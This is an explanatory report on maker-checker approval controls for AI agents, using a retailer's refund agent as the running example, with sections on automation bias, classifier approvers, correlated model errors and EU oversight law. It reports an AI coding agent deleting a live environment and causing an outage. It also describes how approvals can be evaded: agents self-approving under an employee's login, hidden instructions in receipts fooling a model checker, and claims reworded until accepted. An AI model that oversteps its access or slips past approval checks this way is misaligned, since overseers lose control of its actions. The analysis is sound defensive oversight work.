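Singapore's banking supervisor, MAS (2021), calls it vital that a financial firm's board and senior management ensure effective internal controls. The Reserve Bank of India (2026) requires multi-factor authentication for most electronic payments, which means proving the payer's identity in more than one way. A password and a fingerprint identify only one person, so this requirement does not amount to dual control.

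### Carrying the rule over to an agent

When an agent is the maker, the retailer has to meet four conditions:

- The agent and the approver have separate identities and credentials, and the agent's credentials cannot record an approval.
- Nobody approves a refund that they asked for, prepared or changed.
- The refund cannot change after the approval.
- The approver sees the source evidence, such as the order record and the warehouse's report, as well as the agent's summary.

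Tying each approval to the exact call already prevents changes to the call after approval. Filling in the approval prompt from the company's records gives the supervisor evidence that a misled agent can't distort. The retailer still has to give the proposer and the approver separate identities and prevent self-approval.

According to AWS, its AgentCore platform gives each agent a unique identity in a central directory and keeps the agent's keys and access tokens in a vault. In December 2026 the company announced IAM for Agents. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that the service will give every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials. Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* explains that an agent would use these instead of, for example, an employee's permissions. But a separate identity doesn't limit what the agent can do. KBY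 Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) points out that an agent running under a broad role can reach everything that role can.

AWS also recommends having the agent work within the requesting employee's permissions. In an example from Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026), sales and finance staff share one agent. Each request includes the employee's department, so the databases block a salesperson from seeing finance records, even if the agent requests them. This limits what a misled agent can read, but it doesn't separate maker from checker. If an employee is allowed to both prepare and approve refunds, an agent with that employee's permissions may be able to do both too.

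### When an employee approves their own agent's work

Suppose a support employee asks an agent to prepare the $2,000 camera refund under the employee's own account, reads the result and approves it.

When the employee approves a refund they asked the agent to make, the approval doesn't protect against fraud, because the same person decided on the refund, worded the request and released the money without needing anyone else's cooperation. The approval does give some protection against mistakes. The employee may notice that the agent picked the wrong order, but will probably miss an error in their own instructions. Since maker-checker is supposed to protect against both fraud and mistakes, the retailer should count the employee and the agent as one party and require another approver.

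GitHub, a platform where developers store and review code, does the same. A developer proposes a change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the main code. GitHub's Copilot agent can write pull requests too. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells users that if a repository requires approvals, their own approval of a Copilot pull request won't count towards the required number. An earlier version of the page said more explicitly that a developer who asks Copilot for a pull request may approve it, but someone else must approve it too.

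Giving the agent its own identity can make this kind of self-approval harder to detect. If the retailer's log lists the refund agent as maker and the employee as checker, the approval will pass a simple comparison of the two names, even if the employee requested the refund. The log therefore also needs to record who requested the refund, and the gateway should block the payment if that person is also the approver.

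The same reasoning excludes the builder from approving, since the builder could change the agent's instructions so that it proposes refunds for a friend. It also applies to a supervisor who edits the proposal. A supervisor who raises a refund from $200 to $300 becomes the maker of the larger refund, so a second supervisor should approve it.

When a customer starts the request, the supervisor is a separate party, but also the only employee involved. Under the bank rule, an employee needs a colleague's help to commit fraud, but here a dishonest supervisor needs only a friend who files a false claim. The retailer can make this harder by assigning requests to supervisors at random, in the spirit of NIST's advice on rotation. With four supervisors on duty, the friend's claim would reach the dishonest one a quarter of the time.

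A small shop may have only one supervisor at weekends. Where one person performs all the roles, the Missouri standard calls for compensating controls, such as more auditing. The retailer could let that supervisor approve refunds alone and have a manager check each one on Monday. The check would come too late to stop a payment, but the supervisor would know that every refund would be reviewed.

### The Kiro outage

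In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a customer-facing system, which then went down for 13 hours. This account comes from a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources, which The Standard carried via Reuters. The sources said the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder, also drawing on the Financial Times, reports that Kiro had the same permissions as its operator and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval.

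Amazon blames user error, a misconfigured role, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the disruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. It also calls the report of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". The Decoder quotes Amazon as saying it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", so the company accepts that they were. But according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment.

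Both accounts describe access that was too broad and that nobody else had to check. Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production (live) systems. This may mean that a colleague reviews who gets access, or that a colleague reviews what they do with it. Only a review of the actions would stop an agent with valid access from deleting something.

In March 2026, after outages on Amazon's retail site, Fortune (2026) described a reported email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, that set out a plan for a similar control. Junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune that it had not introduced new approval requirements. It also said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in that one an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal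 wiki". A senior engineer who checked that advice against the same wiki might well have approved it.

### Replacing the maker, the checker or both

An agent can take either role, or agents can take both.

| Arrangement | Protection against mistakes | Protection against fraud by one employee |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, person approves | Strong, if the person examines the evidence | Strong if another employee made the request, weaker if an accomplice posed as a customer |
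| Person proposes, agent checks | Useful for mistakes that the written criteria cover | Weak, because the employee only has to get past a model |
| Agent proposes, agent checks | Depends on how often both make the same mistake | Weak, because whoever configures the agents may control both |

Microsoft sells a checking agent for the second arrangement. A company can add an AI approval to a workflow in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Microsoft says the builder writes the criteria and supplies the documents, and the model then approves or rejects each request and gives its reasons. Microsoft suggests using it for requests such as expense claims, invoices and purchase orders.

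Microsoft also states that "AI follows your rules exactly", which is too strong a claim for a language model. One of its sample instructions is to reject expense reports over $500 without a manager's prior approval. Ordinary software can apply that rule reliably by comparing the amount with the limit and looking up the approval. The model is more useful for judging whether a photographed receipt matches the claim.

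AI approval protects much less against fraud. A dishonest employee can reword a rejected claim and resubmit it until the model accepts it, while a colleague would probably become suspicious by the third attempt. The employee could also hide instructions for the model in the receipt. The retailer should limit resubmissions and have a person review large claims.

In Copilot Studio, a builder can combine AI and human approval stages and add conditions that decide whether a request needs another stage. A builder can't assign the same approver to two stages, which Microsoft's *Advanced approvals in agent flows (preview)* lists as a limitation but which is an advantage for maker-checker. The builder still has to make sure the person who made the request isn't one of the approvers.

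GitHub added a similar feature in September 2026. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (GitHub, 2026) explains that Copilot's approval can count towards the number a repository requires. The feature is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files, for example by letting Copilot approve changes to documentation but not to payment code. GitHub cancels Copilot's approval if anyone adds changes afterwards, as it does with a human reviewer's. If a repository requires only one approval and Copilot supplies it, a developer's change can be merged without another person reading it. Before turning the feature on, an administrator should test whether Copilot's approval also counts on pull requests that Copilot wrote.

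*AI agent orchestration patterns*, a Microsoft guide for software architects, borrows the banking term for the third arrangement. Its "maker-checker loop" is a conversation in which one agent proposes something and another criticises it. The maker then revises the proposal and the checker reviews it again, with a chat manager directing the turns. Microsoft's documentation also uses "maker" for the person who builds an agent, which adds to the confusion.

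This loop can improve a draft, but it lacks most of what a bank means by maker-checker. A checker that has suggested several revisions has helped to write the proposal. Both agents also read the same conversation, so hostile text in the customer's receipt can reach the checker. Microsoft notes that agents in this kind of group chat typically don't use tools to change running systems, so connecting the loop to a company's payment system would go beyond that typical use.

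*Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes an optional Kiro setting that lets a language model approve actions the user's own rules don't cover. The model runs each action, blocks it, or asks the user if it can't decide. During a week of internal use, about 30% of actions went to the model. It handled roughly 97% of these without asking the user, referred about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%.

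In an earlier sample, users approved 97.1% of Kiro's requests. The similar figures don't show that the model decides as well as people do, because the two samples contain different actions and neither figure counts the unsafe actions that were allowed. Giri and Raina say no single layer will catch everything, and recommend a sandbox that limits what Kiro's commands can reach.

### Mistakes that both agents make

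Suppose the refund agent gets 2% of refunds wrong and the checker misses 20% of those errors. If the checker's misses are unrelated to what misled the agent, 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.4% of all refunds go through with an error.

Now suppose that the checker shares the maker's blind spot on half of the errors and approves all of that half, which is 1% of all refunds. The checker still misses 20% of the other half, which adds 0.2%. In total, 1.2% of refunds go through with an error.

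With p for the agent's error rate and d for the share of errors a checker normally catches, as in the break-even rule, and s for the share of errors in the blind spot, the rate is

**p × [s + (1 − s) × (1 − d)]**

The shared blind spot cuts the checker's overall catch rate from 80% to 40%. Making the checker better at catching other errors would barely help, because even if it caught every error outside the blind spot, 1% of refunds would still be wrong.

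Models from different developers often make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The errors of each pair had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means rising and falling together exactly. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range among human forecasters. The result hardly changed after the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might have seen in training.

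Using better models may not stop the maker and checker from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were substantially more correlated when the models were individually accurate, or when they shared a developer or base architecture. Kiro's reviewing model currently comes from Anthropic, so if a user's Kiro agent also runs on an Anthropic model, the maker and checker come from the same developer.

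Adding more checkers and taking a vote may not help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

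For approvals, this suggests giving each checker a veto. A veto sends the refund to a supervisor if even one model flags the claim as false, whereas a majority vote would approve the refund if the other models missed the problem. The drawback is more false alarms, because the supervisor must also review any valid refund that a single model flags.

None of these percentages measures the retailer's s. The 87% describes questions that several models had already got wrong, not how often a checker fails when the maker does. Almost all models are also prone to some of the same wrong answers, so two models can agree on one without having much else in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by comparing each pair's agreement with how often other models choose the same wrong answer. A checker that examines a finished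 proposal may also behave differently from one that answers the question itself. To estimate s, the retailer would have to test the checker on refunds from its own records that the agent is known to have got wrong.

The study of Colombian law concludes that reliability has to come from better individual models or from grounding their answers in sources. For refunds, basing the check on the warehouse's record is likely to help more than choosing a different model. Even if both models accept the customer's story, the record can show that no parcel has arrived.

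A second agent can still be worth its cost on the small refunds, which nobody reviews at present. If each check costs 5 cents and catches only 40% of errors, the break-even rule puts the threshold at $6.25, and checking any refund above that saves money on average. The 900 small refunds have an expected loss of $720 a day. The checks would prevent $288 of that and cost $45, a net saving of $243. If the second agent refers doubtful refunds to a supervisor at $3 each, about 80 referrals a day would cancel that saving.

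### Proving who approved

A log entry for a supervisor's approval of a refund proves only that someone used the supervisor's account. An agent working in an employee's browser, under the employee's login, might be able to click the "approve" button itself.

In March 2026, IBM described a design that it had developed with Auth0, which provides login software, and Yubico, which makes hardware security keys. An approval goes through these steps:

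1. An agent on IBM's watsonx.ai platform proposes an action.
2. A consent engine, which plays the part of the policy engine, lets routine actions proceed and holds high-risk ones.
3. Auth0's software contacts the authorised person through a separate channel, using a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication. The request includes the details, such as a $500,000 transfer to a named vendor.
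4. The person approves or rejects the request. For the riskiest actions, they must also tap a YubiKey, a small device that they carry with them.

A security key of this type holds a secret that never leaves the device. When someone taps the key, it signs a one-time challenge with the secret, and the server verifies the signature. An agent can't tap the key the way it can click a button on a screen.

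A one-time code offers less protection against an agent, because an agent with access to an employee's inbox could copy a code that arrives by email. The Reserve Bank of India accepts both one-time codes and hardware tokens. It requires multi-factor authentication for changes to payment limits as well as for payments, and the retailer should ask for the same proof when someone raises the $500 limit or adds a new approver.

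An agent could also start a second request just when the employee expects to tap the key for something else. To prevent a mix-up, the retailer should show the refund's details on a separate device and include them in what the key signs. The signature is then valid only for that order, card and amount, as the EU's dynamic linking rules require for payments.

The tap proves that somebody had a particular person's key. IBM says it proves that a specific, verified human authorised the action, but an employee could lend the key to a colleague, although a PIN or a fingerprint reader makes that harder. The retailer must also compare the key's owner with the person who requested the refund. Without that comparison, an employee could ask the agent for a refund and approve it with their own key.

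## Keeping human review able to catch errors

A supervisor can tap a security key to approve a refund without reading the request. The $187.50 break-even refund is based on the assumption that supervisors catch 80% of the agent's mistakes. Most experiments on people checking an AI's work have found lower rates.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. This bias leads to two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) takes from older human factors research. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For example, the supervisor approves the camera refund because the agent says the parcel has arrived, although the warehouse line on the screen shows it hasn't. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem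 that the system didn't flag, such as an earlier refund that an employee made by phone.

Approval fatigue comes from the number of requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article about the company's coding agent, describes people who click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Even a supervisor who distrusts the agent can stop reading by the 80th request. Trusting the agent too much is a separate problem that can occur even when a supervisor sees only one refund a day.

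Fatigue can also lead people to switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents that work on files. In 80 of them, actions ran with automatic approval, which some users had chosen to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so the user couldn't make an informed decision.

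Experts are also prone to automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 assessments of tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's advice. In 38 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgment after receiving wrong advice. The 560 include cases where the advice was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher. The experts also corrected 29 mistakes after receiving correct advice.

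The strength of automation bias seems to depend on who is tested. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while experts doing realistic work showed little or no bias.

### How often reviewers stop a wrong action

The largest recent experiment is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

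Part of that decline may come from differences between testers, because each tester saw one planted command and the people who get through 50 prompts may be those who click fastest. The testers also had none of their own work at risk, and Anthropic was comparing them with an automated check that it sells.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but passed the on-screen checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

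The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The groups are small, but the results suggest that the retailer should choose supervisors who know its orders and returns well, even if they have rarely used an agent.

People did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Its 113 participants, who worked outside the software industry, each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached. But not every approval was an oversight. In this group, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only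 35% let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

A study by Biro and colleagues is closer to the supervisor's job because it tested professionals on work they know. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that that study's physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted patient messages.

A refund supervisor's job should be easier because they can check a claim against a warehouse record, which none of these people had. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also criticises the field for relying mostly on artificial tasks. Even so, a catch rate of 30% is plausible for the retailer, and it shouldn't count on 80% until it has measured its own supervisors' catch rate.

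### Reading an approval rate

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, though its earlier article gave 93%. The company takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them.

Even a careful reviewer approves nearly everything if the agent is usually right. If 2% of an agent's refund requests are wrong, a supervisor who catches every mistake approves 98% of them. One who catches 80% of mistakes approves 98.4%, one who catches 30% approves 99.4%, and one who never reads the requests approves 100%. At 100 requests a day, the supervisors who catch 80% and 30% of mistakes differ on average by one refusal a day.

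A reviewer can approve nearly every request and still catch most errors. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent Codex approved 99.1% of the requests in a sample of real work, yet refused 90.3% of test cases in which the agent went too far. The retailer therefore can't use approval rates alone to tell careful supervisors from careless ones, and has to know which requests were wrong.

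Claude Code users refuse more often when the agent shows them a plan, rejecting 39% of plans, according to Anthropic. This suggests that people read plans more closely, although someone may reject a sound plan because seeing it written out changed their mind about what they wanted.

As people gain experience with agents, they approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, people with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 or more use it in over 40%. The interruption rate rises from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes this as a move from approving each step to stepping in when something looks unusual. That can work for code, where a developer can often restore the old version,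 but a supervisor who interrupts the refund agent after it has paid is too late to prevent the payment.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A retailer that raises its $500 limit because supervisors approved the last 200 requests may be relying on approvals given without reading the requests.

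### What a weaker reviewer costs the retailer

If supervisors catch 30% of mistakes instead of 80%, the break-even refund rises from $187.50 to $500. Each review still costs $3.

| Share of mistakes caught | Break-even refund | Average loss prevented by reviewing a $250 refund | By reviewing a $2,000 refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $187.50 | $4.00 | $32.00 |
| 30% | $500 | $1.50 | $12.00 |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment | About $1,100 | $0.68 | $5.44 |
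| 5%, as after 50 prompts | $3,000 | $0.25 | $2.00 |

At 30%, reviewing the 80 middle refunds costs $240 a day and prevents $120 of losses, so it no longer pays. Reviewing the 20 large refunds still saves money at 30% but loses money at 5%.

The catch rate may also depend on how many refunds the retailer sends to review. Reviewing the 80 middle refunds as well as the 20 large ones saved about $80 a day, assuming supervisors stayed equally careful. If the longer queue lowered their catch rate on all 100 refunds from 80% to below about 73%, the retailer would do better to review only the large ones.

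### Fewer requests and better screens

This arithmetic favours sending fewer requests, but experiments show that doing so doesn't help by itself. Yan had a second group of 35 people set standing rules before the assistant started, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided every action individually.

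People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most rules left the decision for later. When an unrequested action came up for approval, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the group without rules. Perhaps having rules made them feel protected.

In a third group, a model approved eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the user. This group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no better than the users who saw all 18 prompts. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to set in. For the retailer, a fixed threshold is a better way to shorten the queue than asking supervisors to write their own rules.

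*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* lists another way to reduce prompts, which is to have a person approve a whole plan instead of each step. This suits an agent that edits 40 files for one purpose. The refund agent usually takes only one step worth approving, so plan approval would save few prompts.

A better display can save time without making people more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, an agent from Microsoft Research that works in a web browser. With the existing display, 16 of 31 completed task attempts ended with a wrong result. In one of these, the agent's log listed three items added to a pizza order, and the participant believed it, although the shopping cart showed only two.

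The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With 12 people per study, a modest gain in accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

The pizza order is another reason to put the warehouse record in the supervisor's prompt. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. The retailer could first show the supervisor the order, the claim and the warehouse record, ask for a decision, and then reveal the agent's proposal.

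Refusing should also take no more effort than approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work. If "approve" is one click and "refuse" opens a form with six fields, tired supervisors will tend to approve.

### Planted errors, rotation and time limits

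A supervisor at the retailer rarely sees a mistake. At a 2% error rate, the 20 large refunds a day include about one mistake every two and a half days. Four supervisors share the reviews, so each sees a mistake about once every ten days.

The retailer can plant more invented requests with a known fault, such as an order that an employee has already refunded, and make sure that approving them moves no money. Anthropic's vendor used this method, changing only the text on the screen so that no dangerous command could run. Planted errors measure the catch rate directly, which the approval rate can't do. Planting one a day costs the retailer about $3.

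It is less certain whether planted errors also keep people alert. Some of Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks contained an obvious defect that made the checks fail. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, but if the effect is real, it fades quickly.

Telling people what they missed may help more. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the next three. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice could explain some or all of the gain. The retailer could still tell supervisors about each missed error the same day, since doing so costs almost nothing.

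None of these experiments tested rotation, so the evidence for it is indirect. If fatigue caused the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's sessions, shorter turns might help. The 100 reviews a day take five hours, so four supervisors sharing them would each spend 75 minutes on 25 requests. The retailer can combine rotation with the random assignment that already guards against fraud.

A maximum time per decision probably does harm. In the tissue study, time pressure didn't change how often automation bias occurred (about 7%), but it made the resulting errors larger. The evidence for a minimum time is weak. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, but some of that difference may be time spent repairing the defect. A supervisor might also read something else while waiting for a button that stays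 locked for 30 seconds.

It would be simpler to stop setting targets for refunds reviewed per hour. If supervisors took six minutes per refund instead of three, each review would cost $6. But if this raised their catch rate from 30% to 80%, the break-even refund would fall from $500 to $375.

### Checking a sample afterwards

Reviewing a sample of past refunds can't stop a payment, but it covers refunds that no supervisor saw. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar choice for the US food-assistance programme, between reviewing only the cases an AI flagged and combining those with ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target with flagged cases alone and 25 with both. Adding ordinary reviews still helped when the AI flagged all the errors it could detect, raising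 the number from 21 to 27, because there were other kinds of error it couldn't detect.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably find an agent's errors by reviewing its output, so they need to supervise it while it runs. This argument is weaker for refunds, because better evidence arrives later. Two weeks after the payment, warehouse staff know whether the camera came back and what was in the parcel.

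The sample should therefore include refunds that supervisors approved as well as the small ones that nobody reviewed. If a supervisor approved a refund for a parcel that never arrived, they either missed an error or knowingly took a risk, and a note attached to the approval can show which.

### Letting a classifier approve

Kiro's "Approve for me" setting is one of several that replace the person at the approval prompt with a classifier, here a language model that decides whether proposed actions may run. Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and announced in October that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. Administrators on its Enterprise plan were to get notice beforehand.

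Anthropic describes how it works:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check. So do edits inside the project's own folder.
2. For every other action, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations or the results that tools return, so neither the agent nor hostile text in a file can argue with it directly.
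3. A fast first pass flags anything doubtful. A slower second pass reasons about the flagged actions and makes the final decision.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns why and looks for a safer way.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks a person. In a background run, where there is nobody to ask, the program ends.

OpenAI's reviewer decides on Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox, which a person would otherwise have handled. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that it doesn't widen what the agent may do without asking.

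The published error rates vary a great deal with the test:

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, its employees' real sessions | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 actions |
| Anthropic, invented data leaks | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not measured |
| Anthropic, the commands planted for the paid testers | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| OpenAI, invented cases of an agent going too far | 9.7% | 0.9% of real requests that users had approved |
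| Ji and colleagues, deliberately ambiguous tasks | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The last row comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026), an independent test of auto mode. The user's aim was clear in each task, but its scope or risk was not. The figures cover the 160 of 253 actions that the classifier checked. The other 93 were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check. Counting those, auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier.

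Anthropic's analysis of the classifier's misses found the same weakness. The classifier usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history.

The case for the classifier is that people approve commands they should reject. It blocked 89% of the planted commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that it would have allowed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. The classifier also interrupts people far less. In an example from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 of 10,000 Codex actions would have needed a person's approval. The automated reviewer refused seven of them, and the agent found another way in four of those cases, leaving three questions for the user.

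Anthropic's data from real sessions points in the same direction but is harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that a classifier is better than constant prompts. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and asks for more independent confirmation. He doubts that any classifier could catch an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to download a second, malicious package before running its tests. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

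Anthropic also reports that none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against its models in auto mode. The classifier contributed little to this result, because even without it, the attacks had an average success rate of only 0.09% against the company's latest models.

For a developer who faces hundreds of prompts a day, the classifier is probably the safer choice. The case for using it on the retailer's 20 large refunds is weaker, because a supervisor who handles five requests a day and can check the warehouse record should do much better than a paid tester. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

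Auto mode's design is also poorly suited to refunds. It treats the user's messages as evidence of what the agent may do, so a customer's "please refund my $2,000" would count as permission. A refund classifier would have to base the agent's permissions on the retailer's policy instead.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and assessing creditworthiness, and some systems in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A refund agent probably falls into neither group. The same retailer would need legal advice if it used an agent to decide who may pay in instalments.

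The current text is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. It obliges the company that develops a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people whom the deployer puts in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
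- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- stop it safely.

The developer can build the necessary oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that the deployer must also give its overseers enough training, authority and support.

Awareness is a modest requirement, because people can know about automation bias and still miss errors. After seeing their first results, Dissanayake and colleagues' participants were not noticeably better at judging when they had missed a defect. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer recognises the bias. A deployer that has tested its reviewers with planted errors would have better evidence than one that has only a training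 certificate.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a camera feed against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

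When two people review a match separately, either can stop it if it is wrong. If each caught 30% of errors and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch 51%. They would catch fewer if the second person saw the first's answer and tended to agree with it, so keeping the reviews separate matters.

None of this applies yet. An amending regulation signed on 8 July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, sets start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but developers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

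## Reading product documentation as evidence

A retailer choosing a platform for its refund agent will usually read the vendor's help pages long before it can run a test. These pages are good evidence of whether an approval setting exists, its default value, which tools and channels it covers, its exceptions and who may change it, because the vendor knows these facts and customers who find a mistake will complain.

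The retailer can't learn from the vendor's help pages whether its own administrator has turned the setting on. It also can't learn whether every refund passes through the setting, because the agent may hold a payment key that bypasses the platform. The pages describe how the vendor intends the software to work, so they won't mention a bug the vendor hasn't noticed. They also can't show whether a supervisor reads a request before approving it.

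Statements about a product's limits deserve more trust than statements about its strengths. A vendor has little reason to invent a gap in its own product, so a note that confirmation doesn't cover background runs is probably accurate, and it is much stronger evidence than a promise of "full control".

### Glean's two switches

Glean sells an assistant that searches a company's documents, along with agents that act in other applications such as Salesforce and the task tracker Jira. According to Glean's page *Human-in-the-loop confirmations for write tools*, as it stood at the start of November 2026, the write tool pauses before an agent makes a change, and a panel shows the target application, the record if known, and a short description of the change. The user then allows or cancels it. Several changes can appear together for review, which Glean says leaves the user with "full control" over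 what runs in other systems.

Other parts of the page narrow that claim. Confirmation applies only to interactive sessions in Glean's web app. Behaviour in Slack and Microsoft Teams is "unchanged", but Glean doesn't explain on the page what it was before. For some tools, clicking "Allow" opens a preview that the user can edit. But Google and Microsoft tools that create documents, emails or spreadsheets run as soon as the user clicks, with no chance to edit the text first.

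Removing the prompt takes two settings. An administrator decides whether a tool is eligible to run without confirmation, and a builder ticks a box on the step where the agent uses that tool. A background run needs both before it can change anything without approval. If the retailer built its refund agent on Glean for its support staff, the settings would combine like this:

| Administrator's setting | Builder's box | An employee in the web app | An overnight run |
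|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible (default for new tools) | Unticked (default) | Has to confirm the refund | Is blocked until someone approves |
| Eligible | Ticked | Gets no prompt, and the refund runs | Issues the refund |
| Not eligible | Ticked or unticked | Has to confirm the refund | Is blocked until someone approves |

If the company has enabled Agent Inbox for the agent, Glean can notify users of a blocked run so they can decide on it in the inbox.

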